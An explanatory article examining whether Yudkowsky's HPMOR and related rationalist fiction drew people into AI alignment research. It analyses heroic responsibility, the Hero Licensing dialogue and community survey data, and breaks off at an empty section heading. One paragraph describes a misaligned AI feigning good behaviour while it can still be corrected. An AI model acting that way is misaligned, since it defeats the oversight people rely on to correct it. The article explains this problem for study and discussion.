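# Heroic responsibility in rationalist fiction and the alignment researchers it recruited

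## The stories, the community and the claim about recruits

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a work of fan fiction that tells a new story with the characters and setting of the Harry Potter books. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence (AI) safety researcher, published it in instalments on FanFiction.Net from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. It has 122 chapters and about 660,000 words. Some people who later went into AI safety research say the book helped bring them there. Their accounts raise the question of whether fiction about a clever child who takes responsibility for the fate of the world attracted researchers who preferred solitary theory, urgency and contrarian projects to team experiments. They also raise the question of whether the field worked on different problems as a result.

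In J. K. Rowling's books, Harry Potter grows up unloved in his aunt Petunia's house. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), Petunia has instead married an Oxford professor, and the couple raise Harry kindly on science and science fiction. He arrives at Hogwarts, the school for wizards, "armed with Enlightenment ideals and the experimental spirit", as Yudkowsky puts it in the blurb. There he experiments on spells with his classmates Hermione Granger and Draco Malfoy to find the rules behind magic. The plot covers one school year and is not about AI, but by the last chapters Harry is planning to restore everyone's health and youth. The book also named an idea that readers took from it, *heroic responsibility*, the view that an outcome remains your fault even after you have handed the problem to whoever is officially in charge.

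HPMOR set the pattern for *rationalist fiction*, in which characters solve problems by explicit reasoning that the reader could follow and imitate. The rules of the setting stay fixed, and the author supplies enough information for a reader to reach the answer before the hero does. In his preface, which the fan-culture wiki Fanlore reproduces in its article *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky promises mysteries that are "solvable, and meant to be solved". Two of the successors that Fanlore lists deal directly with AI. In *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), by a writer called Iceman, a games company builds an AI whose only goal is to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies. In *Branches on the Tree of Time* (2013), by Alexander Wales, a time traveller helps rewrite the faulty goals of Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films.

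It is much harder to establish how many alignment researchers read these stories than how many read HPMOR. At least one, Yudkowsky, certainly read *Worm*, a web serial of about 1.75 million words about people with superpowers. In HPMOR's *Author's Note, Ch. 99-101*, he urged his audience to read it because its characters use their powers intelligently. The claim about recruits rests almost entirely on HPMOR.

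### From the story to the institutions

Yudkowsky already had places to send his readers. He co-founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*. In February 2009 he started LessWrong, a discussion site seeded with the Sequences, his essays on how people reason badly and how they might do better. The people and institutions that grew up around the essays and the site make up the *rationalist community*. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which took its name in 2012, teaches courses in reasoning skills. The community overlaps with *effective altruism* (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

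Readers could find all of this easily. The preface on FanFiction.Net pointed to a second site, hpmor.com, and advertised what was there, including "How to learn everything the main character knows" and job openings at "a related nonprofit". In another note, Yudkowsky asked readers to go to LessWrong and read the Sequences, and called the novel a mere shadow of them. For a time he tied the pace of publication to donations. When someone offered to give the institute $10,000, he asked for the donor's name so that he could work out how close the story had come to "the 4-day update threshold", according to Fanlore.

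The author's notes from the last months of 2013 show most fully how Yudkowsky directed HPMOR readers towards MIRI and CFAR. In October he gave a technical talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with an HPMOR meetup on campus the following evening. In December he asked readers to donate to MIRI, where the investor Peter Thiel had offered $250,000 in matching funds, and to CFAR, where other donors would match up to $150,000. He closed by saying, in the language of role-playing games, that anyone who wanted to be a player character had to get involved in "the Plot", which, seen from a hundred million years on, would much more likely concern artificial intelligence or an advance in human rationality than anything else. HPMOR certainly brought in money. Timelines quotes a count in which four of MIRI's larger donors in 2013 had first encountered it through HPMOR, though this is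 evidence about donors rather than researchers.

### The alignment problem and two ways of working on it

The alignment problem is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want, including systems more capable than the people who build them. *Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017) explains part of the difficulty. Suppose the designers program a goal, U, that differs from the goal they had in mind, V. A capable system that maximises U has a reason to act as though it were pursuing V for as long as people can still correct it, because a correction would leave it with less U. Good behaviour under observation is therefore weak evidence that U and V are the same. The designers also can't simply check the system's plans, because it searches a wider range of strategies than they could consider. The AI with the ponies is a comic example of the same problem, in which a very powerful system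 pursues a goal that sounds benign.

*Theoretical alignment work* approaches this through argument and mathematics, with few or no experiments on existing models. One branch, *agent foundations*, seeks a mathematical account of goals, decisions and reasoning in ideal agents. An example is "Probabilistic metamathematics and the definability of truth", a talk that Paul Christiano, a co-author of Yudkowsky's, gave at Harvard in October 2013. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define its own truth. If it could, one could construct a sentence that is true exactly when it is false. This is a problem for an AI that has to judge whether it can trust its own reasoning, or that of a successor built on the same lines. Christiano, Yudkowsky and their co-authors replaced truth with probability. They proved that there is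 a coherent way to assign a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ such that, whenever a < P(φ) < b, the system is certain of the statement "a < P(φ) < b". Because the inequalities are strict, the system can know its own probabilities as precisely as it likes but never exactly, and this avoids the paradox, which requires exact knowledge.

*Empirical alignment work* trains, tests or inspects actual AI models, usually in teams. In 2017 Christiano, by then at OpenAI, and colleagues there and at DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without defining a backflip in advance. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked closer to a backflip, about 900 times in all. A program fitted a reward function to those choices, and the robot trained on the reward. Christiano did both pieces of work, which suggests that a research style is not a fixed trait of a person.

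### Whether the author meant to recruit

404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic*, a news story about Emmett Shear's brief time running OpenAI, says Yudkowsky wrote HPMOR "explicitly as a recruiting tool". It cites no source for this, and its writer admits to not having read the book. Fans were already complaining in 2011 that the story was bait for followers and donors. In 2012 the economist James D. Miller, who had given money to Yudkowsky's institute, praised it as an "excellent marketing strategy". Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* reposts passages from a blog popular with rationalists. In them, the blogger recalls that Yudkowsky wrote the fan fiction for the sake of AI safety, that friends gently doubted the plan, and that he proved them wrong. All of these are outsiders' interpretations of his motives.

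Yudkowsky's fullest account of why he wrote the novel is *Hero Licensing*, an imaginary conversation set in 2010 that he drafted mostly in 2014. His younger self gives several reasons. His nonfiction book on rationality was going slowly (while HPMOR was appearing, he had an acquaintance sit with him to keep him working on it), and he wanted to find out whether he could still write fast. He disliked the way fiction treats supposedly intelligent characters. He also thought that nonfiction conveys facts while fiction conveys experiences, so a story might teach thinking skills that two years of blogging had failed to teach. When a sceptic called Pat asks whether all this is meant to matter eventually for saving the world, he answers "Mm, more or less."

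A masked visitor, who is plainly the Yudkowsky of 2014, laughs at how carefully the younger Yudkowsky avoids stating his real hopes, and doubts his excuse that he is testing his writing speed. The visitor then lists what HPMOR will have achieved by 2014: more reviews than any other Harry Potter story on a site with over 500,000 of them, at least 15 million page views, and a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad who came to several MIRI workshops. The younger Yudkowsky puts the chance of a success on that scale at about 10%. The visitor presents the medallist as good news, but the younger Yudkowsky had not mentioned wanting one. Because the text was written after the event, it is only suggestive evidence of what Yudkowsky intended in 2010.

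His notes from when the book was coming out are less polished and more useful. In December 2013 he remarked that he was writing the story "for fun", a few paragraphs above the appeal for MIRI. Earlier that month he had told readers that MIRI, his employer, was giving him working time for the next chapters, which suggests that it saw some use in them by then. The clearest statement is in *Author’s Note 119* (Yudkowsky, 2015), which he posted as the serial ended and used to advertise for mathematicians to do technical work on alignment. Further down, among things he found hard to explain briefly, he mentioned why a story of this sort should be "a good way to recruit International Mathematical Olympiadists" to that work. Yet in the same note he described the early chapters as a wacky thing he did in his downtime.

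His statements suggest that he hoped from early on to spread habits of reasoning he thought would matter for the world's future. They also show that by 2013 he was using his audience to find donors and staff, and that by 2015 he was describing the book as a good way to find gifted young mathematicians. They do not show that he set out in 2010 to write a recruiting tool for alignment research, and "explicitly" is the wrong word for an aside made five years later.

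They contain no appeal for loners or contrarians either. The preface warns that not everything the protagonist does "is a lesson in wisdom". In *HPMOR*, a 2025 interview about the making of the book, Yudkowsky told Gretta that Harry was him at eighteen, with two of his character scores, wisdom and constitution, swapped and "all the brakes taken off". He did ask for mathematicians, on behalf of an institute that did mathematics. This makes the evidence that follows harder to interpret. A recruit who proved theorems at MIRI may have done so because olympiad medallists like theorems and MIRI had little else on offer, not because of Harry's temperament. The field was also so small that a handful of arrivals could change its overall direction. By one listener's account, Yudkowsky told a conference in 2014 that only four people in the world worked on the problem full time, by his own strict definition.

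### Four links in the claim

The stories could have changed alignment research in the way supposed in the larger question only if four things are true, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

- The fiction reached future alignment researchers, in numbers that matter. Surveys and personal histories bear on this.
- It selected for a certain temperament. Testing that means comparing people who came through the fiction with people who came by other doors.
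- It shaped its readers. Here one needs to know what they were like beforehand, or to hand the book to some people at random and withhold it from others. Yudkowsky plainly believes that fiction can do this: in *Hero Licensing* he credits A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, a novel he read as a child, with the idea that people who use techniques of rationality ought to be awesome.
- The resulting people changed which problems the field worked on. The record of research has to settle this one, along with who paid for it and which experiments were possible at the time.

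*Selection* means that a story attracts people who already have a trait, or repels those who lack it. *Shaping* means that a story changes the traits or aims of its readers. In an invented class of 100 mathematics students, 20 prefer to work alone. All 100 start HPMOR, and 15 of the 20 finish it, as do 15 of the other 80. Half of those who finish prefer to work alone, compared with a fifth of the class, although the book has changed nobody. (Yudkowsky encourages this kind of selection in his preface, where he tells anyone who still dislikes the story after chapter 10 to give up.) In a second class of 100 with the same mix, everyone finishes, and the book shapes some of them, so that 50 prefer to work alone by the end. A researcher who meets only people who finished the book will find in both classes that half prefer to work alone, and can't tell from that whether selection or shaping was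 the cause.

*Counterfactual influence* is the difference a story made compared with what the same person would have done without it. Suppose six of these readers go into alignment research and all six thank HPMOR, but four would have arrived a year later anyway through LessWrong or a friend. The book then added two people to the field and gave the other four a year's head start. Its influence on which problems people worked on could be larger, if coming through HPMOR led the four to join MIRI instead of a machine-learning laboratory. That influence could also be zero, if MIRI would otherwise have hired other mathematicians for the same jobs and given them the same problems.

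## What the stories themselves say about heroes, experiments and helpers

In HPMOR, Yudkowsky makes Harry repeatedly misjudge the people he won't ask for help, and these mistakes do great harm. A reader could still conclude that clever people should save the world on their own, because Harry says things that suggest this and some of his secret plans work.

### Telling Professor McGonagall

The idea of heroic responsibility comes out of an argument about bullying. Chapters 66 to 75 of HPMOR follow Hermione, who is tired of people treating her as Harry's companion and joins seven other girls in trying to become heroines in their own right. They decide to go after the school's bullies, though in *Chapter 71* one of them points out that if they found any, they would "all get squished like bugs". Another, Lavender, scoffs at the safer idea of exploring a forbidden corridor, because breaking rules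 that the headmaster practically invites you to break doesn't make anyone a heroine.

By chapter 75, bullies have hurt one of the girls, Hannah, and Harry has dealt with them through a scheme of his own. Hermione disapproves. She says that in his place she would have done the responsible thing and told Professor McGonagall, the deputy headmistress, and let her take care of it. On this view, a student who notices a problem is responsible for reporting it, and once McGonagall has the report, she becomes responsible for solving it.

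Harry answers that there is another sort: "You could call it heroic responsibility, maybe". It means that whatever happens is always your fault. He rejects the excuses that you followed the school rules, that someone else was in charge, or that you tried your best. If Hermione tells McGonagall and the bullying goes on, Hermione is still the one responsible. Her job ends only when the other girls are permanently safe. LessWrong's *heroic responsibility*, the site's reference page on the term, summarizes this as a duty "to get the job done no matter what", without shifting responsibility for finishing it on to others.

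Harry's speech allows Hermione to tell McGonagall about the bullying, as long as she doesn't treat the report as the end of the matter. She would meet every condition in the speech if she told McGonagall, checked a week later whether the bullying had stopped, and went to the headmaster if it hadn't. But it is a poor guide to who should do what. Suppose three students see the same bullying. Under Hermione's rule, once one of them reports it, none of them has to do anything more. Under Harry's, each remains wholly responsible whatever the others do, so they need some other way to decide who goes to McGonagall and who keeps watch. Harry doesn't offer one, and he had simply gone ahead with his own scheme.

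The word "fault" causes the other difficulty. It could mean that you caused the harm, that you deserve blame for it, or that you have committed yourself to preventing it. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes*, written for a fan-made audio version, report that Yudkowsky endorsed a Reddit discussion of the chapter for its replies. In the reply that the notes quote, a reader called PlacidPlatypus argues that it doesn't matter whose fault something is, and that responsibility "refers to what you are willing to do about it". This is the commitment reading, and if Yudkowsky agreed with it, he had given Harry a harsher phrase than he needed. (The phrase has a comic ancestor. In the epigraph to chapter 2, someone readily accepts the blame on the grounds that nobody else present is capable of being responsible.)

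### Harry's fault analysis

In chapters 88 and 89, a mountain troll gets into the castle, and Harry reaches Hermione too late to save her. When McGonagall later talks to him about who was responsible, he explains the idea again, this time in engineering terms. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 20*, where LessWrong readers discussed chapter 90 as it appeared, quotes the passage. Harry says the purpose of a fault analysis is to change what happens next time. Someone who steps off a cliff gains nothing by blaming gravity, which will be the same tomorrow, and blaming people who won't act differently is just as pointless. He concludes that he should blame only himself, because his own actions are the only ones he can change by assigning blame.

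Harry's argument assumes, without defending it, that McGonagall is like gravity. He speaks without looking at her, as though to "a child who was certain not to understand". Yudkowsky is portraying a grieving eleven-year-old, and readers in the thread disagreed about whether he also meant the speech as advice. One complained that the idea was too loosely defined to distinguish looking for what you could have done from "feeling like a horrible person".

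Yudkowsky puts a warning in the next chapter, HPMOR's *Chapter 91*. Severus Snape, the potions teacher, blames himself for the death of Harry's mother. He comes to the door Harry is guarding and supposes that McGonagall has sent him to show Harry where taking the blame for Hermione's death will lead. Harry brushes him off by conceding that Snape's guilt is greater than his own.

Then, in HPMOR's *Chapter 93*, McGonagall changes. She tells the whole school that she is ashamed. She had taught her students to obey her, so when an older student could have held off the troll while someone looked for Hermione, only the Weasley twins defied her and went to help. She had offered to resign as deputy headmistress and head of her house, but the headmaster, Albus Dumbledore, had refused. She tells the twins, who expected her to expel them, that they were right to disobey in a situation she hadn't foreseen,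 although wisdom does not lie in "flagrant and needless defiance of authority". In the scene just before, she recalled her own rule for an emergency, which is to work out what is right and do it regardless of the consequences to you, even if that means changing your role. Her version of heroic responsibility is for someone in charge, and she uses it to reform an institution from inside.

The chapter opens with something close to an experiment. Harry thinks in four voices named after the school's houses, and the cynical one, Slytherin, formally predicts that events will always look as though people can't be saved or taught and "will never help us with anything important". McGonagall's speech counts against the claim that people can't be taught. Harry then interrupts her to ask for points for Susan Bones and Ron Weasley, who had helped him get past the adults and students trying to stop him.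 Susan says that others he never saw held up the gamekeeper for about a minute so that Harry could get away. McGonagall asks who else helped, and seven more children stand up. The kindly Hufflepuff voice asks what happened to Slytherin's prediction. Harry had counted almost no helpers because he had been running away from them.

Harry also misjudges his parents. After having them taken out of the school for their safety, he opens their letter expecting "complete indignant fury". His father writes that protecting his parents matters less than having adults who can help when he is in trouble, and that children have no moral duty to protect grown-ups. By the end of the chapter, Harry tells McGonagall that everything he said to her was "hurtful, and hateful, and wrong". She replies that she knew, and had wanted to do better anyway. His harsh speech had moved her, so the comparison with gravity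 fails.

At the end of the chapter, Quirrell, the teacher of defensive magic, watches the two of them and thinks that this won't be enough, while Harry silently refuses to accept that Hermione is dead. By morning Harry has taken her body and hidden it by magic, without telling anyone who might have stopped him.

### Does the plot reward acting alone?

The best evidence that the novel rewards heroic responsibility is Harry's theft of Hermione's body. He lies to Dumbledore about it and keeps the body safe for weeks, and Hermione returns to life in chapter 111. If he had left the matter to the adults, they would have buried her. Readers who want to believe that one determined person with a secret plan can beat death will find support for that belief in the novel.

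Harry's other great secret goes much worse. Quirrell persuades him that Bellatrix Black, a prisoner in the wizards' prison Azkaban, is an innocent victim, and the two of them break her out. Harry keeps this from Dumbledore and McGonagall, so the people best placed to suspect Quirrell don't know the most damning fact about him. Quirrell turns out to be Voldemort, who murdered Harry's parents, and he also arranged Hermione's death. He had won Harry over partly by agreeing that most other people are fools, and Harry's low opinion of the other adults around him left him dependent on Quirrell.

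Hermione's career also counts against a simple lone-hero reading, though less than it first appears to. She commands one of the student armies in Quirrell's mock battles, and she chooses her own cause and recruits her own group for it. But one reading, in HPMOR Podcast's *(68) Production Notes*, is that she remains a support character, and later chapters give some evidence for it. In HPMOR's *Chapter 119*, the public believes that she defeated Voldemort because Harry made up a cover story giving her the credit. The story is generous to her, but Harry decided on it alone, while exhausted and without asking her, and he spends part of the chapter wondering what she will say.

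The strongest restraint on Harry comes from his enemy, Voldemort, who has heard prophecies that Harry will bring about the end of the world. In chapter 113, Voldemort forces Harry to take an Unbreakable Vow, a magically binding promise not to destroy the world or risk destroying it. Harry may set the Vow aside only if he thinks keeping it would itself end the world and a friend in whom he has honestly confided agrees. At the end of the book, the Vow stops Harry from ending the secrecy around magic, a plan he had thought obviously good. He realises that spreading such power could have killed everybody, and that his own judgement would not have stopped him.

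The Vow matters at least as much as the speech in chapter 75 when considering what future researchers might have learned from the novel. Someone who takes responsibility for the whole world can destroy it through a confident mistake, and a sensible safeguard is another person who knows the real plan and can refuse it. But the novel has no name for this safeguard as quotable as "heroic responsibility", the name used in its one speech on the subject.

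### Experiments on magic

Harry starts out believing in tests. In chapter 1 his parents are quarrelling over whether magic exists, and he proposes writing to Hogwarts for a demonstration, since the experimental method exists "so that we don't have to resolve things just by arguing". In chapter 2, before McGonagall lifts his father into the air, Harry makes his father agree not to call it a conjuring trick and his mother agree not to claim that magic fails in front of sceptics. Scientists call this preregistration, which means deciding in advance what would count as a result so that nobody can explain it away later.

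In chapter 22 of HPMOR, Harry and Hermione form a research team, with Harry as "theorist" and Hermione as "experimenter". Harry suspects that the silly words of spells don't matter, because it makes no sense to him that the universe would require anyone to pronounce "Wingardium Leviosa" correctly. If so, the words work only because wizards expect them to. To test this, he finds spells that Hermione doesn't know and gives her instructions that are sometimes subtly false. If he is right, a mispronounced spell should work whenever she thinks the pronunciation is correct.

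Within an afternoon, the experiments disprove Harry's theory that a spell's effect depends on what the caster believes. The spell "Oogely boogely" produces a bat, which glows in the dark only if the speaker holds the vowels for lengths in the ratio 3 to 1 to 2, whatever Hermione believes. A spell does fail if Harry tells her nothing about what it is for, but if his description is vague or partly wrong, it still has the effect given in the book. Harry bangs his head against a wall, while Hermione, who has done the casting, rather enjoys herself.

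He has a similar experience in chapter 17, when he tries to compute with a device that lets him travel back in time by up to six hours. He plans to receive a slip of paper with two numbers and multiply them. If the product is the number he wants to factorise, he'll send the same slip back, and if it isn't, he'll change the numbers and send those. The only self-consistent history should then be one in which the slip already has the right answer. The slip that arrives reads "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" in his own shaky handwriting, and he is frightened enough to copy it out and send it back. In chapter 23 he and Draco investigate why wizards seem to be growing weaker. They collect information about families and find that magic behaves like a trait carried by a single gene, which undermines Draco's belief that marriage with non-magical people is to blame.

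So it's difficult to read HPMOR as an argument against experiments, or even against doing them with other people. But Harry gets his greatest powers mostly by reasoning. Wizards believe that they can transform only whole objects. In chapter 28 Harry reasons that an object's boundary is a human convention with no basis in physics, and he transforms part of an eraser. Later he works out that Dementors, the monsters that guard Azkaban, embody death rather than fear, and this lets him destroy one, which no wizard has done before. A reader in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 20* says he did both by ignoring what wizards believe and concentrating on his own beliefs. Harry did use some trial and error, since he had to try several ways of picturing matter before he could transform part of the eraser. Still, a young mathematician could reasonably conclude that experiments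 are for ruling out bad ideas, and that the greatest achievements go to whoever has the deepest insight.

Harry's experiments also fade from the story. TV Tropes, a wiki of storytelling conventions, lists his search for the rules of magic as an "aborted arc", and a reader in *[FINAL CHAPTER] Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread* (2015) had expected more experiments on where magic comes from. Yudkowsky had a plot about Voldemort to finish, and a long series of tests with unclear results, shared among a dozen people, is hard to make exciting. Most laboratory research looks more like that than like the experiment with the bats.

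### Confidence without a licence

*Hero Licensing*, an imaginary conversation in which Yudkowsky explains why he wrote HPMOR, is his fullest defence of attempting things that other people think are beyond you. Pat, a sceptic who knows Harry Potter fan fiction well, is appalled that Yudkowsky has never written any, can't name one of its awards and hasn't read all of Rowling's books. Yudkowsky answers that Pat is demanding to see his "hero license", meaning proof of status before he may attempt something that would bring him more.

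The dispute about manners rests on a disagreement about probability. Pat starts with the 500,000 stories on the site and discards nine tenths as bad and nine tenths of the rest as uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious competitors. He generously puts Yudkowsky in the top tenth of those, allows for better stories on other sites, and gives him about a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing the best one. Yudkowsky arrives at 10% by imagining bets. He would happily bet $1 on success to win $20, but he would get nervous about betting $4 on failure to win $1. A 10% chance means odds of 9 to 1 against success, which is roughly midway between 20 to 1 and 4 to 1 on a logarithmic scale.

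Pat then asks what has to go right and multiplies the probabilities: 80% that Yudkowsky stays enthusiastic, 50% that he writes fast enough, 25% that the book matches the one in his head, and 50% that he learns quickly enough as he goes. The product is 5%, which doesn't yet account for whether readers will like the book. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The factors aren't independent, because an enthusiastic author writes faster and learns more. If an enthusiastic Yudkowsky had a 90% chance of writing fast enough and a 90% chance of learning quickly enough, the chance of all three would be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%, while Pat's figures for the same three give 20%. A project can also succeed in ways that aren't on the list. And each added step lowers the product, so a sceptic can make the estimate almost as low as he likes by asking for more steps.

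These are good objections to Pat's arithmetic, but they don't show that 10% was right. Yudkowsky admits that the figure came from intuition, which he says he has trained by betting on small things and checking the results. He bet, for example, on whether some cryptic notes on a whiteboard were about a computer game (they were) and whether two characters in a television series would have sex (he put the odds at 5 to 1 against, and they did). He also reports a test in which he gave ten ranges, each of which he thought 90% likely to contain the true answer, and exactly one missed. That is the right score, but ten questions are too few to show much, since someone whose ranges contained the answer only 75% of the time would still miss at most one about a quarter of the time.

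The confidence Yudkowsky recommends depends on the task. When Pat asks what he would think of somebody who had read a few popular physics books and wanted to be the world's greatest physicist, he answers that many different books could beat all existing Harry Potter fan fiction, but there is only one true law of physics to find, and nobody can realistically find it "without working alongside other physicists". He would send an ill-informed critic of economists to a textbook. He also refuses to justify a project with a tiny chance of success by pointing to the size of the prize.

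AI alignment seems to fall on the physics side of that distinction. Later in the dialogue Yudkowsky describes it as much more constrained than fiction, since an idea has to take the right mathematical form and satisfy many requirements at once, with little room for error. By his own reasoning, a newcomer should want plenty of colleagues. He replies, in effect, that there were hardly any in 2010. Another sceptic, Maude, insists that if the problem mattered, academics would already be working on it. When that argument fails, she suggests that grant-makers must have looked into it and decided it could wait. Yudkowsky asks where their analyses are, and the masked visitor asks which grant-maker would lose a bonus if the problem were important and everyone neglected it. Yudkowsky uses the term *civilizational inadequacy* for this sort of failure, in which people leave important work undone because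 nobody's pay or reputation depends on doing it.

The argument from incentives shows that a neglected problem can be a real one, and a physicist or an economist could agree without feeling insulted. It is much less help to a reader deciding whether to trust their own contrarian idea. Pat points out that crackpots also have reasons they can't communicate, and Yudkowsky concedes that he doesn't really know what goes on in their heads. He also chose his example after it had worked. A dialogue about *The Art of Rationality*, the nonfiction book his younger self is writing in the same scene, would have made a less inspiring case. The younger Yudkowsky has similar hopes for that book, and the masked visitor talks about being able to drop it if it fails.

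### Effort, odds and rules

Yudkowsky had been writing about the duty behind Harry's speech for years before he wrote the speech. LessWrong lists his January 2008 essay "Something to Protect" beside the definition of heroic responsibility, and he reused the title for the last chapters of HPMOR. He argues in the essay that people become good at reasoning when they care about something more than about being reasonable. If your child's life depends on the answer, you'll drop a favourite method as soon as you see it doesn't work.

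"Trying to Try", from October 2008, is even closer to chapter 75. Yudkowsky starts from Yoda's advice in *Star Wars* to do or not do, because there is no try. He thinks that people who say they will try often switch, without noticing, from aiming to succeed to aiming to make a respectable attempt. That is far easier, so they stop at the first plan that would look respectable. When Harry tells Hermione that trying your best is no excuse, he is repeating the essay's point. The point has little to do with working alone, since a research team can fool itself in the same way by steadily publishing competent papers on a problem that none of its members expects to solve.

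In "On Doing the Improbable" (2018), Yudkowsky complains that most people need far too much faith in a project to stick with it. He estimates that to keep working on the Sequences, HPMOR or AI alignment for more than a few months after the first real difficulty, they would have had to believe the odds were about ten times better than the ones he started with. A reader who took this to heart might well choose a long shot in mathematics over a steady programme of experiments. They might equally join a laboratory and work on its least promising problem, since the advice is about accepting poor odds and doesn't favour either method.

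*Project Lawful*, a very long serial that Yudkowsky began in 2021 with a co-author writing as lintamande, further explores whether "whatever it takes" includes doing wrong, a question that chapter 75 leaves open. Its hero, Keltham, comes from a world where people learn from childhood to reason carefully and keep their word. He wakes up in a country allied with Hell. He won't trade his rules about honesty and agreements for a better chance of winning, because he thinks a promise is worthless if it lapses whenever the stakes are high enough. That is a firmer limit than anything in Harry's speech. Yet when Keltham learns what Hell does to people, he secretly prepares to destroy all of creation unless the gods make Hell stop, and very few people are in a position to check his decision.

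### The final exam

The sharpest contrast between what Yudkowsky wrote and what he asked of his readers came near the end of HPMOR. Chapter 113 leaves Harry naked and holding only his wand, facing Voldemort and 36 armed followers. In a note at the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky told readers that this was their final exam and that they had 60 hours, until just after midnight Pacific time on 3 March 2015, to post a way for Harry to escape immediate death. If they found one, the story would continue to chapter 121. If they didn't, they would get "a shorter and sadder ending". Harry had to succeed by his own efforts, with abilities he had already shown. No one would come to rescue him, because everyone who might have helped thought he was at a Quidditch match.

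Although Harry had to act as a lone hero, the readers worked together. They argued over proposals on Reddit and LessWrong, found flaws in one another's plans and posted their answers as reviews on FanFiction.Net. Several proposed the trick from chapter 28, in which Harry transforms part of an object. In chapter 114, Harry keeps Voldemort talking while he turns a speck of matter at the tip of his wand into a thread too fine to see, runs it around his enemies' necks and pulls it tight. The readers had passed the test, and the story continued to chapter 122.

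The exam taught readers to pool their ideas. One good answer was enough for everybody, so each extra person helped even if most of them failed. If each of 500 readers had an independent 1% chance of finding a solution, the chance that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. This approach works very well for puzzles whose correct answers anyone can recognise, such as olympiad problems and some theorems. A programme of experiments needs people to depend on one another for months, with one building the equipment and another running it, and 500 people looking separately for a brilliant idea can't substitute for that. The exam gave readers almost no practice in dividing up work this way.

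Yudkowsky's stories contain a lone hero who needs helpers, experiments that humble a theorist who later triumphs by theory, and a defence of long shots that makes exceptions for physics. What a reader took from them depended a good deal on the reader, so it can't always be learned from the text. The host of the HPMOR Podcast found chapter 75 hard going, "because I am not a hero or a god". He had already learned its idea of responsibility from his parents, and that idea was one of the main reasons he began to doubt their religion. For him, the chapter's speech gave a name to something he had believed since childhood.

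## What surveys show about how researchers arrived

Surveys provide fairly good evidence that more LessWrong users found the site through HPMOR than by any other route, and that Yudkowsky's writing is among the strongest influences on people who work to improve the long-term future. They don't show whether people who came through the novel do different research from their colleagues, because none compares how people arrived with the kind of alignment work they later did.

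### How many people came through the novel

LessWrong holds an irregular census of its users. In the 2023 census, which had 558 responses, 149 people said that HPMOR had led them to the site. That was 28.5% of those who answered the question, ahead of the blog Slate Star Codex and its successor, Astral Codex Ten (16.3%), and friends (11.1%). HPMOR also came first, at 21.5%, among people who had been in the community for five years or less, all of whom joined after Yudkowsky had finished posting chapters. When the census has offered "other fiction" as an answer, only about 1% have picked it, so HPMOR accounts for nearly all the arrivals through fiction that the census has recorded.

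Most LessWrong users are not alignment researchers. In the same census, 82 people said they worked in or studied AI. If HPMOR had brought them to the site at the same rate as everyone else, it would account for about 23 of them, and some of those 23 would be building AI products rather than working on safety. Respondents are also volunteers, and their number has varied from 3,083 in 2016 to 61 in 2020. They tend to be young enough for a book to affect their careers. According to *2022 Survey Results*, the mean age was 27 in the censuses from 2009 to 2014 and 28 in 2016.

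HPMOR is a much smaller source of recruits for effective altruism as a whole. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, the most common ways of first hearing about the movement were a personal contact (16.3%) and 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice (12.8%). Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* found that HPMOR was the most frequently mentioned book after those of the philosopher Peter Singer and *Doing Good Better* by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. But in the 2024 survey, only about five of the 111 people who said a book had introduced them to effective altruism named HPMOR.

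The true figure is higher, because the EA Survey has no separate category for the novel and some people mention it after choosing "LessWrong". The share of respondents introduced to effective altruism through LessWrong has also fallen, from 39.1% in the 2014 survey to less than 10% in 2024. This doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people now come through the site, since other routes, especially 80,000 Hours, have grown a great deal.

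Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants to effective altruist organisations, surveyed a group much closer to alignment research. Between September and November 2020, it invited 242 people to fill in a questionnaire about how they had come to their work, and 217 did. It offered each of them $200 for what was probably about three hours' work. Many worked on risks from advanced AI or planned to, but others worked on preventing pandemics or recruiting people to effective altruism.

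Open Philanthropy chose whom to survey by asking well-connected advisers to suggest people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good and who had mostly come to their attention since mid-2017, so the sample wasn't random. As a rough test, an adviser should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop a magical force from barring the person from the field. Some of the advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about. The respondents were therefore people who had impressed one funder's network, and someone working quietly on an unfashionable theory would have been less likely to be invited.

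Eli Rose, who ran the survey with his colleague Claire Zabel, read all the origin stories and gave each person up to three tags for how they had first met effective altruism or related ideas, including rationalist ones. The most common tag was personal contact, at about 26%, and HPMOR had its own tag. Open Philanthropy found that a somewhat larger share had come from LessWrong and HPMOR than in that year's EA Survey, though the two surveys sorted their answers differently. A larger share would be expected if the novel's readers were drawn more to AI and other long-term risks than to, say, global poverty.

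Rose's tagging rules affected the results. If a friend casually recommended HPMOR and the person loved it, read it all and ended up spending a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose tagged the novel and not the friend. He reasoned that anyone could have played the friend's part, whereas "HPMOR has to be HPMOR", but admitted that the distinction might be ill-advised. On a broader definition, another person was involved in 36% of first encounters. In the EA Survey, a reader whose friend recommended HPMOR could easily have chosen "LessWrong" or "personal contact". Rose's rule also assumes part of the answer to whether people would have arrived without HPMOR, since a friend who recommended it might otherwise have recommended the Sequences.

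The timing is at least consistent with the novel having played a role. Respondents first encountered these ideas at a median age of 20, and the median year was 2015, when the novel finished its serialization.

### How much the reading mattered

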